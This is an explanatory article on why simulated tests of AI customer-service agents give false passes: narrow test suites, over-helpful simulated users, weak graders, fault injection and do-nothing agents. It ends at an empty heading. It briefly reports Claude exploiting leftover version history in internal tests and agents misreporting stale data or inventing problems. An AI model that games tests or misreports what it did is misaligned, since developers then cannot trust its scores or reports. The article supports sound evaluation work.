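# How simulated tests pass AI agents that fail: easy test suites, over-helpful simulated users and judges that read only the final message

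## The parts of a simulated test of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, which are functions in other software that look up an order, change a booking or send money. Companies use these agents for customer support, where a mistake can cancel the wrong flight or pay the wrong person. Developers often use simulation to measure how often an agent does its job correctly before customers use it. In the simulation, a second language model plays the customer, the tools work on an invented database, and a program or another model checks whether the agent succeeded.

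*Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the usual reasons for testing this way. Developers can reproduce the test and run it on every change to the agent across thousands of tasks, and the agent's mistakes don't harm real customers. Testing this way is also fairly cheap, though the price depends heavily on the model. *TAU-bench Airline*, a Princeton University leaderboard with models up to August 2025, lists costs between $0.31 and about $180 for running one agent through a full set of airline tasks. Anthropic also warns that a simulated test can create false confidence if it doesn't match how people really use the agent.

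### One run, from scenario to pass rate

The reference design for these tests is τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a benchmark of customer service in online retail and airlines that the company Sierra released in June 2024. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *τ-bench*. Sierra calls it the de facto standard in *𝜏³-Bench* (March 2026). Sierra is judging its own product, but Anthropic's guide and the Princeton leaderboard also use it.

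The simulated refund desk in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) is small enough to follow step by step. It has seven tools, including one that looks up an order, one that checks whether the order is eligible for a refund, and one that pays the refund. Mohammadi built it to test graders, so it uses a fixed script in place of an agent. Replacing the script with an ordinary agent and adding a simulated customer would give the desk all the parts of a full test.

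A run begins with a **scenario**, which consists of a starting database state, a user with a goal, and a rule for deciding success. For example, a customer named Dana bought a $54 kettle ten days ago and wants her money back, and the shop accepts returns for 30 days. The correct ending is a single refund of $54. A **suite** is the set of scenarios whose results the developer combines into one figure. τ-bench has 115 retail scenarios and 50 airline scenarios. Mohammadi's desk generates six kinds of scenario: full-price refunds, refunds with a restocking fee, expired return windows, non-refundable items, orders that belong to somebody else, and orders the shop has already refunded.

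The **mock environment** holds the data and the tools. In τ-bench's retail domain, it contains 500 invented users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent has 15 tools, seven of which change the data. The tools that read or change the database are Python functions, so the same call on the same data always has the same result. Each run should start from a clean copy of the environment. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier runs.

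A **written policy** sets out what the agent may do. At Mohammadi's refund desk, the agent must first identify the customer, then find the order and the rules that apply to the item. It must run the eligibility check before it pays anything. If the order qualifies, the agent refunds exactly the authorised sum; otherwise it escalates the case. Software enforces only some of a policy's rules. In τ-bench, a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile produces an error, but the airline's cancellation rules exist only in the policy document, with the warning that "the API does not check these for the agent". Mohammadi's refund tool pays out even if the agent never ran the eligibility check, as a real payment system would, so an agent can break the policy and still send the right sum to the right person.

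The **simulated user** is a language model with a **user brief**, private instructions about who it is playing, what that person wants and what they know. In one τ-bench brief, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The agent never sees the brief, so it has to ask for this information. The simulated user sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls, so it can learn what the agent did only from the agent's messages. It ends the run by sending a fixed stop signal.

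The **agent** receives the policy and a list of its tools. At each step it either writes to the user or calls a tool, and τ-bench allows it at most 30 actions per task. The full record of messages, tool calls and tool results is the **trajectory**. When the conversation ends, a **grader** decides whether the run succeeded, and the **pass rate** is the share of runs it counts as successes.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the simulated user its own tools in a telecom domain, where the customer may have to switch off airplane mode on a mock phone while the agent works on the account. It also generates tasks automatically from small building blocks and adds new kinds of success check, such as whether the phone has a connection at the end.

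Google Cloud's *Simulate agent behavior* describes a commercial tool with much the same design. A language model first generates scenarios from the agent's instructions and tool definitions. Each scenario has an opening message and a hidden "conversation plan", which sets the simulated user's goals and its reactions to certain questions. A model then plays the user, for at most five turns by default, while the system records the agent's responses and tool calls. Google Cloud recommends the procedure to developers who don't yet have data from real customers and therefore have the least to compare a simulation with.

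### How τ-bench decides that a run succeeded

τ-bench's grader is mainly a **state check**, a program that compares the data at the end of the run with the data that ought to be there. For each task an annotator writes down the changes that a correct agent would make to the database. The program compares the resulting database with the one that the agent left behind, and it also searches the agent's messages for any facts that the user needed. Yao and colleagues write the score as a product:

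r = r_action × r_output

Each factor is 1 or 0. The first is 1 only if the two databases are identical, and the second is 1 only if the agent's messages contain every required item. In Mei Davis's case, the agent must return the water bottle with the refund going to the right credit card, change nothing else, and mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64 somewhere in its messages. The score doesn't depend on how the agent words its messages or which records it looks up.

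This works only if the brief permits a single correct ending. If the brief left out the preferred payment method, the simulated user might choose a different card each time, and the program would fail an agent that made no mistake. The benchmark's designers wrote each brief, ran an agent on it, read the trajectory and revised the wording until they saw no ambiguity left. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times with one model and inspected the tasks it rarely or never solved. This procedure is good at finding tasks where agents fail unfairly, but less suited to finding tasks where they pass unfairly, because an undeserved pass does not lower the score.

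Yao and colleagues concede that a score of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success. Their example is an agent that issues a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation. The policy forbids this, but the final database is the same as if the customer had confirmed.

In one experiment, they deleted the policy from the agent's instructions and ran the tests again. The success rate of gpt-4o, the strongest model they tested, fell from 33.2% to 10.8% in the airline domain, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% in retail. Retail rules are close to common sense, and the researchers infer that most of the retail successes came from using the tools intuitively. A good retail score is therefore weak evidence that an agent follows the written rules.

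### Repeated trials and pass^k

A language model may handle the same request well on one occasion and badly on the next, and a shop with thousands of customers cares about both. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure for this, **pass^k** ("pass hat k"): the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of a task, averaged over the tasks. For a task with n runs, of which c succeeded, the estimate is

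pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. Suppose that the agent serves Dana four times and succeeds three times. Then pass^1 is 3/4. There are six ways to pick two runs out of four, and three of these pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 1/2. By the same count pass^3 is 1/4 and pass^4 is zero. The older measure pass@k gives the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and it rises with k where pass^k falls. It suits a programmer who can discard failed attempts, which a refund desk cannot do.

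In τ-bench's retail domain, gpt-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the drop would be much larger, with all eight runs succeeding only about 2% of the time. So the tasks must differ a good deal, with some that the model solves almost every time and others that it almost never solves.

Repeating a test does not correct errors in the grader. An agent that skips the eligibility check in every run gets a perfect pass^8 if the grader does not detect the omission. False passes matter more as scores rise, because companies are more likely to deploy the agents. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* (2026) reports that the best text agents with explicit reasoning, built on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, score about 85% on single runs. Sierra has corrected and enlarged the task set since 2024, so this figure is not strictly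 comparable with gpt-4o's. Still, nobody would have deployed an airline agent that failed two times in three, but a company might deploy one that scores 85%.

### Three graders and what each one sees

Graders differ first of all in their evidence. Anthropic illustrates this with an agent that closes a conversation by announcing that it has booked a flight: the message is one thing, and whether a reservation exists in the database is another. The steps that led there are a third. For Dana's refund the evidence looks like this:

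| Grader | What it sees | What it can establish about Dana's refund |
|---|---|---|
| Reply-only judge (a language model) | The user's request and the agent's final message | The agent reported a refund of $54 |
| State check (a program) | The data at the end of the run and the expected data | The shop paid one refund of $54 on the right order |
| Trajectory judge (a language model) | Every message, tool call and tool result | The agent did or did not check eligibility before it paid |

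Developers often combine several kinds of checks. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent uses one program to confirm that the ticket is closed and the refund processed, another to look for required tool calls such as an identity check, and a language model to rate the conversation for empathy and clarity. Inspecting the agent's steps does not always require a language model, since ordinary code can check a simple rule such as "the eligibility check must come before the refund."

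### Where an agent that fails can pass

A **false pass** is a run that the test counts as a success even though the agent failed or broke a rule it had to follow. Suppose the only defect of the agent at the refund desk is that it never calls the eligibility check and relies on whatever the customer mentions. The test can miss this defect at three points.

The suite can miss this failure if every scenario resembles Dana's, with an order well inside the return window. The right sum then always goes to the right customer, and a state check passes every run. One expired order would expose the agent, because the database would show a refund where the expected data has none. Expired orders are an **empty category** in this suite, a kind of situation in which the agent may fail and for which there is no scenario. An empty category can mislead even when every pass is genuine. If the eligibility tool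 never times out during the test, the results don't show how the agent handles a timeout, however good the grader is.

So the developer adds an expired order. Omar bought his kettle 45 days ago, and under his brief, the simulated user should give the date only if the agent asks for it. But the model playing Omar mentions in its first message that he knows he is past the 30 days. Language models in this role can reveal information they should withhold, an error known as **premature disclosure**. Now that it has this fact, the agent declines the refund and escalates the case. The final data is correct, so the run passes, although the agent again skipped the check. It would have paid the refund to a real customer who didn't mention the date. A simulated user can also be too easily satisfied. In Amazon's tool, according to AWS's *User simulation* documentation, the model playing the customer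 decides when it has reached its goal, and the conversation then ends.

Suppose, finally, that the simulated Omar does withhold the date and the agent refunds him $54. The suite contains the hard case and the simulated user has followed its brief, so whether the test catches the mistake now depends on the grader. The agent ends with the same friendly sentence it wrote to Dana, confirming the refund. If the two customers also made their request in the same words, a reply-only judge cannot tell the forbidden refund from the permitted one. A state check catches Omar's refund because the money should not have been paid, but it misses the agent's mistake with Dana, where the agent broke the same rule and the database still came out right.

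## Test suites that leave out the ways an agent fails

Developers say a task follows the **happy path** when the customer is clear and cooperative, every tool works and the policy allows the request. Dana's refund is an example, and a test suite can easily fill up with similar cases.

### How a suite comes to hold mostly happy paths

AWS's guidance for agent developers, *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, lists testing only the happy path as a common mistake. AWS recommends that suites also cover broken components, such as a tool that returns an error, and breakdowns between cooperating agents, such as lost messages. They should also cover disruptions of the business process around the agent, such as a late approval or a change another team makes to the data format. According to AWS, developers miss these business-process disruptions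 most often because every tool still responds while the work goes wrong. AWS gives no figures, and the page recommends the company's own testing services. But the advice fits the way mock environments work, since a lookup in τ-bench, for example, never times out unless somebody programs the timeout.

The way people write scenarios can narrow a suite too. Writers usually imagine a customer's request and then work out which tools a correct agent would call. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, argue that the tool combinations in a suite then depend on what happened to occur to the writer, since nobody surveys the possible combinations. In a corrected version of τ-bench's tasks, they found that the 50 airline tasks need only 30 different sequences of tool calls, and the average solution has fewer than three calls. The retail tasks are somewhat more varied, with 75 different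 sequences in 114 tasks.

Having a language model write the scenarios, as Google Cloud's tool does, may not help much. Keren and colleagues gave the model GPT-6 Luna the airline's policy, its tool definitions and the existing solutions, and asked for 100 tool sequences. Only 56 were different. Their own method, which samples from a statistical model, produced 68 different sequences out of 100 at the same lengths, and it repeated short runs of tools much less often. The evidence is modest, because GPT-6 Luna spread its calls slightly more evenly over the individual tools and nobody checked whether either set of sequences made sense. It also concerns only variety, and a varied suite could still consist entirely of permitted requests from polite customers.

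Quality control can remove hard scenarios along with broken ones, such as those with a wrong expected answer or a user brief that lacks a necessary fact. A simple way to screen out broken scenarios is to have an agent attempt each one and reject those it fails, but an agent may also fail a valid scenario because it is hard. Keren and colleagues use a version of this check but give the agent hints, which are the correct tool calls in shuffled order with some details blanked out. They tested the check on τ-bench tasks that other researchers had already reviewed for errors. Nearly every task it accepted was valid, but it accepted only 75% of the valid airline tasks and 83% of the valid retail tasks.

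When the check rejects a task, the researchers' program regenerates it, and after repeated failures it switches to a different tool sequence. If a task fails the check after the program has made it harder, the program tries simpler versions. Keren and colleagues don't report whether the valid tasks they lost were harder than the others, but they probably were, since the check rejected them because an agent failed them. Some very hard tasks still pass the check. The finished set includes 15 that every tested agent failed, and the researchers found all 15 valid when they inspected them by hand.

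### What an empty category does to the score

Divide all the requests that customers really make into m categories. Let w₁ be the share of requests in category 1 and s₁ the agent's success rate there, and so on for the others. Then

true success = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ

where the shares add up to 1. The suite's pass rate has the same form, but its weights are the shares of scenarios in the suite. An empty category has a weight of zero there, however common it is among real customers, so the agent's success rate in that category has no effect on the score.

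Suppose the suite's categories cover 70% of real requests, and the agent's 90% pass rate is accurate for those categories. They then contribute 0.7 × 0.9 = 63 percentage points to the agent's true success rate. The other 30% of requests add nothing if the agent fails them all and 30 points if it never fails, so the true rate can be anywhere from 63% to 93%. The width of that range always equals the share of requests that the suite doesn't cover. Adding scenarios from the covered categories would make the 90% more precise but wouldn't narrow the 30-point range.

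It looks unsafe to assume that the agent does about as well on the untested 30% as on the rest, given the results in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared twelve models on four safety benchmarks covering three risks: carrying out harmful requests, obeying instructions an attacker has planted in the data the agent reads (prompt injection), and breaking rules to meet a target. The four rankings agreed no better than chance would predict, with a Kendall's W (a measure of agreement from 0 to 1) of 0.10. GPT-5.4 had one of the lowest scores for carrying out harmful requests, 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but attacks on it succeeded in nearly all of 250 prompt-injection tests. Grok 4.20 had the worst score for harmful requests and the best result on the same injection tests.

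Some of this disagreement may come from differences between the benchmarks' methods. One of the four also barely separates the models, because ten of the twelve had no failures on it. Still, GPT-5.4's results differ so much that a developer who had tested only for harmful requests would have had no warning of the other weakness.

A suite can also include a category but give it too few scenarios. Suppose 20% of refund requests concern expired orders, but only 5 of the suite's 100 scenarios do. An agent that handles every valid order correctly but wrongly refunds every expired one will score 95% in the test and 80% on real requests. If the suite records each scenario's category, the developer can correct this by calculating a pass rate for each category and weighting it by the category's share of real traffic. Reweighting can't correct for a category with no scenarios, because it has no pass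 rate.

A request category's share of traffic doesn't reflect how much harm its failures do. Leaving out a category that makes up 1% of requests changes the success rate by at most one point, even though that category may contain the agent's most harmful mistakes. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 safety benchmarks for agents and found only two that weight failures by severity. In the other 38, sending an unnecessary notification may count the same as sending $10,000 to the wrong account.

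### How many scenarios a category needs

One scenario is enough to make a category non-empty, but a single pass is weak evidence. Suppose that the agent fails a fraction p of all the requests in a category, and the developer draws n scenarios from it at random. The chance that the agent passes all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any p for which such a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open:

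p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Scenarios in the category, all passed | Highest failure rate not ruled out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% (no information) |
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

For large n the bound is close to 3/n. The formula has no value at n = 0, but an agent passes zero scenarios out of zero whatever its failure rate, so no failure rate is ruled out. Four passes out of four are compatible with an agent that fails half the time. In Li and colleagues' study, the ten models without a failure each faced 50 cases, so by this formula any of them could still fail up to 5.8% of the time.

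Mohammadi's refund desk has six categories of scenario, and a developer would have to run 6 × 59 = 354 scenarios without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 5% in each. τ-bench has 165 scenarios across its two original domains. Each category also carries its own 5% risk of error, so checking more categories makes it more likely that at least one of the bounds is wrong.

The bound assumes that the scenarios are independent draws from the category. Ten versions of Dana's refund with different names and prices are closer to one draw than to ten, and running one scenario ten times adds no new draws. If a suite contains many near-copies, the real uncertainty is greater than the formula gives.

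A reader can make this calculation only if the developer publishes the number of scenarios in each category. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives these numbers for a simulated workplace used to study whether agents leak information, cause damage or do deficient work. Its 210 tasks fall into 12 kinds of work, from 4 tasks in information retrieval and analysis to 30 in financial operations. An agent that passed all 210 would look very safe, with an overall bound of 1.4%, but the bound would be 53% for information retrieval and analysis alone and 9.5% for financial operations.

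Luo and colleagues also count the tasks for each of nine ways to fail, from 27 tasks in which the agent might destroy or tamper with important resources to 148 in which it might leak sensitive data. Most tasks allow several kinds of failure, so the counts add up to 667. They run each task under 16 conditions and describe the result as 3,360 challenges, but only the 210 tasks count towards the bound.

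### Audits that look for empty categories

To find gaps in a test suite, a developer needs a list to compare it with. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) offers one with six axes: control decisions, trajectory quality, tool use, security, memory and efficiency. The paper gives each of 15 published benchmarks a 0 on an axis if the benchmark doesn't test it, a 1 if the tasks involve it without scoring it directly, and a 2 if the benchmark scores it directly. Nine of the 15 got a 2 for tool use, four for security, three for trajectory quality, two for control decisions, one for memory and none for efficiency. τ-bench got a 2 for tool use and control decisions and a 1 for the other four axes.

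The control axis is the most useful of the six for somebody writing a suite. It distinguishes whether an agent needs to act, ask a question, refuse, stop, seek confirmation or recover from an error. At the refund desk, the agent should act on Dana's eligible order, refuse Omar's expired one, and stop if the shop has already refunded the order. None of Mohammadi's six kinds of scenario centres on an ambiguous request, a step that needs the customer's approval, or a tool that fails. This hardly matters at a desk built to test graders, but a developer who borrowed its scenarios to test an agent would start with none for asking a question, seeking confirmation or recovering from an error.

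The scores deserve some caution. Mazaheri and Mazaheri say the scores are their own judgments, which nobody has independently replicated. The paper also lists the 15 benchmarks in both the text and the table of scores, but each list has three names that the other lacks. OSWorld-Human, which mainly measures whether agents take more steps than necessary, appears in the text but not in the table, so the finding that no benchmark strongly covers efficiency may depend on which list one uses.

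Li and colleagues' review is larger and covers only safety. For each of the 40 benchmarks, they recorded which of ten risks it mainly tests and which it touches on incidentally. Nine benchmarks mainly test risks between several agents, seven test memory, six test privacy, and six test loss of human control. None mainly tests robustness and reliability, though seven touch on it. The researchers' definition of robustness includes behaving the same way when a request is reworded, not acting on invented facts, and not letting one early mistake spoil the steps that follow. Failures of this kind are everyday problems for a refund desk and can happen without an attacker.

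The zero applies only to safety tests. Li and colleagues excluded benchmarks that measure only how well agents do their tasks, and some of the work on reliability is in those benchmarks, including the repeated trials in τ-bench. The first author assigned the categories alone, and three language models then looked for errors. The models suggested no change in 99.1% of cases, but the researchers warn that this probably overstates how reliable the categories are, because the models could see the existing answers.

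The review also found that 24 of the 40 benchmarks measure only unsafe behaviour and don't check whether the agent does any useful work. An agent that refused every request would do very well on them. These suites leave out ordinary, permitted requests, which happy-path suites have plenty of.

### Measuring coverage by tool sequences

Keren and colleagues' method, TASTE, measures how much the correct solutions differ from one another and doesn't need a list of failures. It compares only the names of the tools and their order. Dana's refund might have the sequence *identify customer, find order, check eligibility, pay refund*. Omar's would be the same except for *escalate* at the end.

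The distance between two sequences is the smallest total penalty for edits that turn one into the other. Inserting or deleting a tool adds 1. Replacing a tool adds 0.33 if the two do similar jobs, such as searching for direct flights and searching for flights with one stop. It adds 0.66 if the jobs differ but both tools only read data or both change it, and 1 if one reads data and the other changes it. If escalating a case changes data, as paying a refund does, Dana's and Omar's scenarios are 0.66 apart. Keren and colleagues also use a type-token ratio. They take every run of two consecutive tools in the suite, divide the number of different runs by the total number, repeat this for runs of three to six tools, and average the results. A low ratio means the suite often repeats the same runs of tools.

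TASTE creates new scenarios by starting with the tools, which reverses the usual order. A statistical model builds sequences one tool at a time, choosing each tool based on the two before it. A language model labels each sequence as plausible or implausible. The statistical model then favours combinations from the plausible sequences and avoids those that made a sequence implausible, such as changing a reservation after cancelling it. After 3,000 attempts, 86.7% of the airline sequences it produced were plausible, compared with 6.7% when a program picked tools at random.

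TASTE draws 2,000 sequences for each domain from this model, groups similar ones, and keeps one from each group. Language models generate a customer and database records to fit each one. They then make the scenario harder by making the customer vaguer and less cooperative and by adding decoys, such as a flight on the right route that has no free seats. Producing 278 scenarios for the airline, retail and telecom domains cost $725.

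The generated tasks distinguished agents that had scored the same on the original ones. With Gemini 3 Flash playing the customer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 72% on the original airline tasks. On the generated airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64% and Gemini 3 Flash 34%. Keren and colleagues tested 11 combinations of agent and simulated user in each domain, and scores fell in all but two cases. DeepSeek 3.1's retail score stayed at 47% with one simulated user, and Qwen-32B's telecom score rose from 28% to 31% with the other.

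The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall is due to wider coverage. The average airline solution grew from 2.84 tool calls to 11.36, and agents do worse on longer tasks. The step that made scenarios harder lowered success rates by a further 36% to 55% in the comparison the researchers used to choose a model for that step. No experiment widened the coverage while holding length and difficulty fixed.

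Length also inflates the coverage figures. The average distance between airline sequences rose by 124%, but longer sequences have more room to differ, and in all three domains the distance grew proportionally less than the length. When TASTE and GPT-6 Luna were compared on sets with the same lengths, their average distances were almost equal (3.51 for TASTE and 3.34 for GPT-6 Luna). TASTE's type-token ratio was still clearly higher (0.84 against 0.49), so the gain in variety is probably real but smaller than the 124% suggests.

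The lower scores also don't estimate how the agents would do in service, because TASTE chooses possible and plausible sequences without data on how often customers make such requests. If requests that need eleven tool calls are rare, 34% is too low an estimate for Gemini 3 Flash, just as 72% may be too high.

Comparing tool sequences misses some differences that matter at a refund desk. A full refund and a refund with a restocking fee use the same tools in the same order, so the distance between them is zero. Yet an agent could easily get one right and the other wrong. A suite could have excellent coverage by this measure and still contain no scenario with a fee.

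### Incomplete lists and coverage tables

A developer could fill every row of such an audit and still miss the failure that matters, because the list of categories may be incomplete. Differences between the published lists suggest that this is a real problem. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) groups the failures reported in 27 papers into six clusters. One is a decline in performance as material accumulates over a long task, which is not among the nine kinds of failure in Workerville. Late approvals and changed data formats, which AWS considers the most neglected problems, don't clearly fit any of Li and colleagues' ten risks. The lists differ partly because some name causes and others name consequences, but a test suite based on any one of them would still leave out the failures missing from that list.

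Workerville shows a gap that a list by type of work would not reveal. Luo and colleagues kept the tasks the same and varied the agent's surroundings: a supervisor who pushed for shortcuts, colleagues who treated rule-breaking as normal, and memories that encouraged it. Averaged over six models, agents disclosed information without authorisation in 16.5% of runs with none of these influences and in 60.1% of runs with two of them. With all three the rate fell to 50.3%, so adding up the separate effects doesn't predict the combined effect. A developer who ran the tasks only in neutral surroundings would have had scenarios for all 12 kinds of work and all nine kinds of failure, but missed most of the disclosures.

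If the table's row for expired orders has no tests, the suite contains no evidence about expired orders, even if the table is also missing other rows. The objection is right, though, that a full table doesn't prove a suite complete.

A developer with real customers can also estimate how incomplete the list is. If 30 conversations in a random sample of 200 fit none of the categories, roughly 15% of traffic is outside the list and counts as uncovered in the calculation. Before launch, there are no such conversations to sample. AWS advises developers to add a scenario after every incident and to review the suite each quarter. This lengthens the list over time, but each addition then follows a failure with a real customer. TASTE can find unforeseen combinations of tools before a customer encounters them, but it works only with the tools and policy that the developer supplies and would not produce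 a case such as a late approval.

A large count in a row is much weaker evidence of coverage than a zero is of a gap. Li and colleagues found seven benchmarks with memory as a main subject. Six of them deal specifically with memory, and all six test whether an attacker can plant something harmful there. None of the seven tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction when the software shortens a long conversation to save space, which can happen without an attacker. A refund suite with 30 scenarios labelled "tool timeout" could have a similar gap. The lookup might succeed on the second try in all 30, or the grader might accept any polite apology. The count would still be 30, so the developer would learn more by breaking a tool or the agent on purpose and checking whether the pass rate drops.

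## Testing the suite with broken tools and broken agents

Developers can break a tool on purpose, for example by making a lookup time out or return a wrong value, to see how the agent copes. If the pass rate collapses, the agent needs work. Broken tools also provide scenarios for categories that would otherwise stay empty. Developers can also break the agent itself to check whether the suite distinguishes a bad agent from a good one. The suite needs work if the pass rate hardly changes.

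### Breaking a tool

Engineers call the deliberate breaking of a component **fault injection**. For an agent, a small program sits between the agent and its tools, passes the calls along, and at chosen moments returns something other than the tool's real response. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, describe a workbench that does this in a controlled way:

1. The agent does the task with working tools, and the program saves every response.
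2. The agent starts the same task again. The program replays the saved responses but replaces one of them with a fault, such as a timeout on the first lookup.
3. If the agent now makes calls that it didn't make before, the program sends them to the real tools.
4. The developer finds the point where the two runs part and checks how the agent behaved from there on.
5. The developer changes the agent, for example by adding automatic retries, and injects the identical fault again.

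Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so some differences could be due to chance. Mazumder and Lia repeated 36 of their 120 scenarios and got the same passes and failures each time.

The developer also has to give each scenario with a tool fault its own rule for success. Suppose the eligibility check times out during Dana's refund. If it works on the second call, the agent should pay the $54. If it keeps timing out, the agent should escalate, because the policy forbids paying without the check. In that second case, a state check that still looks for a $54 refund would fail an agent that escalated and pass one that paid without the eligibility check. Mazumder and Lia wrote a success rule for each of their 12 fault types. After a timeout, for instance, the agent must admit the failure and not invent the missing answer.

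### How often the fault reaches the agent

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, injected faults while 15 models worked on two benchmarks: 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks, chosen because an earlier review had found no errors in them, and GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and file handling. When their program injects a fault, it picks one of seven types at random:

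| Fault | Share | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 30% | No answer within the time limit |
| Server error | 25% | A message that the server failed |
| Rate limit | 20% | A message that there were too many requests |
| Network error | 15% | A refused or broken connection |
| Partial failure | 5% | Incomplete or cut-off data |
| Invalid response | 3% | Data the software can't read |
| Empty response | 2% | Nothing |

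Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's robustness as its success rate with faults divided by its success rate without them, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench and somewhat lower, but still high, on GAIA. They conclude that most models recover reliably from these faults, but add that the faults cover only a small part of what agents encounter in deployment.

The result is weaker than it looks, because few of the faults seem to have reached the agents. The program breaks 20% of tool calls, but according to the published pseudocode it then retries the call up to three times before the agent sees anything. The retries succeed with chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The share of calls that return a fault to the agent is therefore

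0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about one call in fifty. An agent that makes ten calls would meet at least one fault in 1 − 0.979¹⁰, or 19%, of its runs. Even if it failed every one of those runs, it would keep about 81% of its successes. With three calls it would keep 94%. A score near 1 on such a test can't show much about recovery from faults, since an agent with no ability to recover would also do fairly well.

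Tool failures had a clear effect in another experiment, where each task probably contained more of them. In *AgentCE-Bench*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked agents to complete a partly filled timetable within limits on each slot and on the whole grid. They then rejected 10% or 30% of tool calls at random. Performance fell noticeably at 10% and further at 30%, whatever the length and difficulty of the task, and it fell most on tasks with many empty slots and many misleading options. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one model and 54 course timetables, and the paper gives no overall figure for the drop. The model needed about 156 steps per task when nothing failed. If most of those steps are tool calls, a 10% rejection rate means about 15 rejections per task, whereas many runs in the experiment by Rabanser and colleagues probably had none.

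A fault can also miss the agent if it is in a tool that the agent never calls. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) chose tools that a correct solution needs, then removed one in some runs and renamed a parameter of one in others, but the agent encountered the fault in only 71% and 74% of those runs, respectively. Kraishan excluded the remaining runs from the analysis. Including them would credit the agent with surviving a fault it never encountered, so a report on fault injection should give the number of runs in which the fault reached the agent.

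Tests with broken tools should also measure how much results vary without any fault. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended with the same data only 63.3% of the time. A developer who compared each faulty run with a single clean run would therefore see a difference in more than a third of cases even if the fault had no effect. Only the missing tool clearly lowered the rate of matching a clean run, to 39.9%. After a timeout the rate was 59.6%, which is within the normal variation.

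### Faults that come without an error message

Four of the seven listed faults, which make up 90% of cases, produce an error that an agent can respond to without understanding the data. Kraishan compared faults of this kind with one that the agent has to infer. Six models worked through 24 tasks in areas such as trading, travel booking and file management. In each faulty run, one call timed out, named a tool that no longer existed, failed because of a renamed parameter, or returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number 20% to 60% off or a list with an item missing.

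| What the tool returned | Runs in which the agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

The last row matters because agents sometimes report problems that don't exist, so part of the 58.8% is probably not detection either. A language model labeled the cases, and it agreed with a human on 86% of the 92 cases used to check it. It could judge only what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed the error but didn't mention it counts as having missed it.

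Mazumder and Lia found the same pattern with different tasks and agents. On average, their five agents passed 92% of scenarios with timeouts, server errors, refused permissions or changed data formats, but only 47.5% of those with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. In one scenario, the user asks for India's current population and the tool returns the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, labelled with its year. Three of the five agents presented that figure as current.

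Simple fixes did little for these quiet faults. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success on timeouts from 3 cases in 10 to all 10, but retrying doesn't help when the tool has already returned a wrong answer as if it were correct. Success on stale data stayed at 3 or 4 cases in 10 with every fix that Mazumder and Lia tried. When Kraishan told two models to check after each call whether the result was what they expected, they caught wrong values in 59.6% of runs, compared with 60.6% without the instruction. Models that reason at length before acting noticed faults of all kinds less often than their ordinary counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points.

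Quiet faults can also get past the grader. Agents that received a wrong value still ended with the same data as the clean run 60.4% of the time, almost as often as agents that received correct values. Kraishan's explanation is that a wrong value the agent only reads affects what it tells the user but not the database. Suppose the refund desk's lookup gives Dana's purchase price as $75. If the agent quotes that price but the payment tool correctly refunds $54, a grader that checks only the final data passes the run. τ-bench's search for required facts would catch the mistake only if the annotator had listed the price as one of them. Adding quiet faults to a suite therefore helps little unless the grader also checks what the agent tells the customer.

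### An agent that does nothing

Breaking the agent can be even easier than breaking a tool. The simplest broken agent never calls a tool or writes anything useful. It should score zero, but it can pass a state check in scenarios where the database should end unchanged. If the airline's policy forbids the cancellation that a customer wants, and the annotator has listed no facts that the agent must mention, then both factors in τ-bench's score are 1 for an agent that does nothing. In a 2025 audit of agent benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues found that τ-bench counted empty runs as successes.

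Adding requests that the agent must refuse helps fill a gap in the suite, but an agent that crashed at the start of the run may pass those scenarios too. Suppose 30 of 100 scenarios should end with unchanged data and require nothing else. An agent that does nothing at all scores 30%. One that does nothing in those 30 but completes half of the other 70 scores 65%, so it looks mediocre rather than broken.

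The developer can fix this by requiring evidence that the agent reached the right outcome. At the refund desk, the expected data for Omar's expired order could include an open escalation case, and the grader could require a message that gives the reason for the refusal. The do-nothing agent would then fail. The developer can next test the suite with an agent that escalates every request without reading it. That agent would pass the stricter data check in Omar's scenario, so the suite needs enough customers like Dana to lower the agent's score.

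### Small harmful changes

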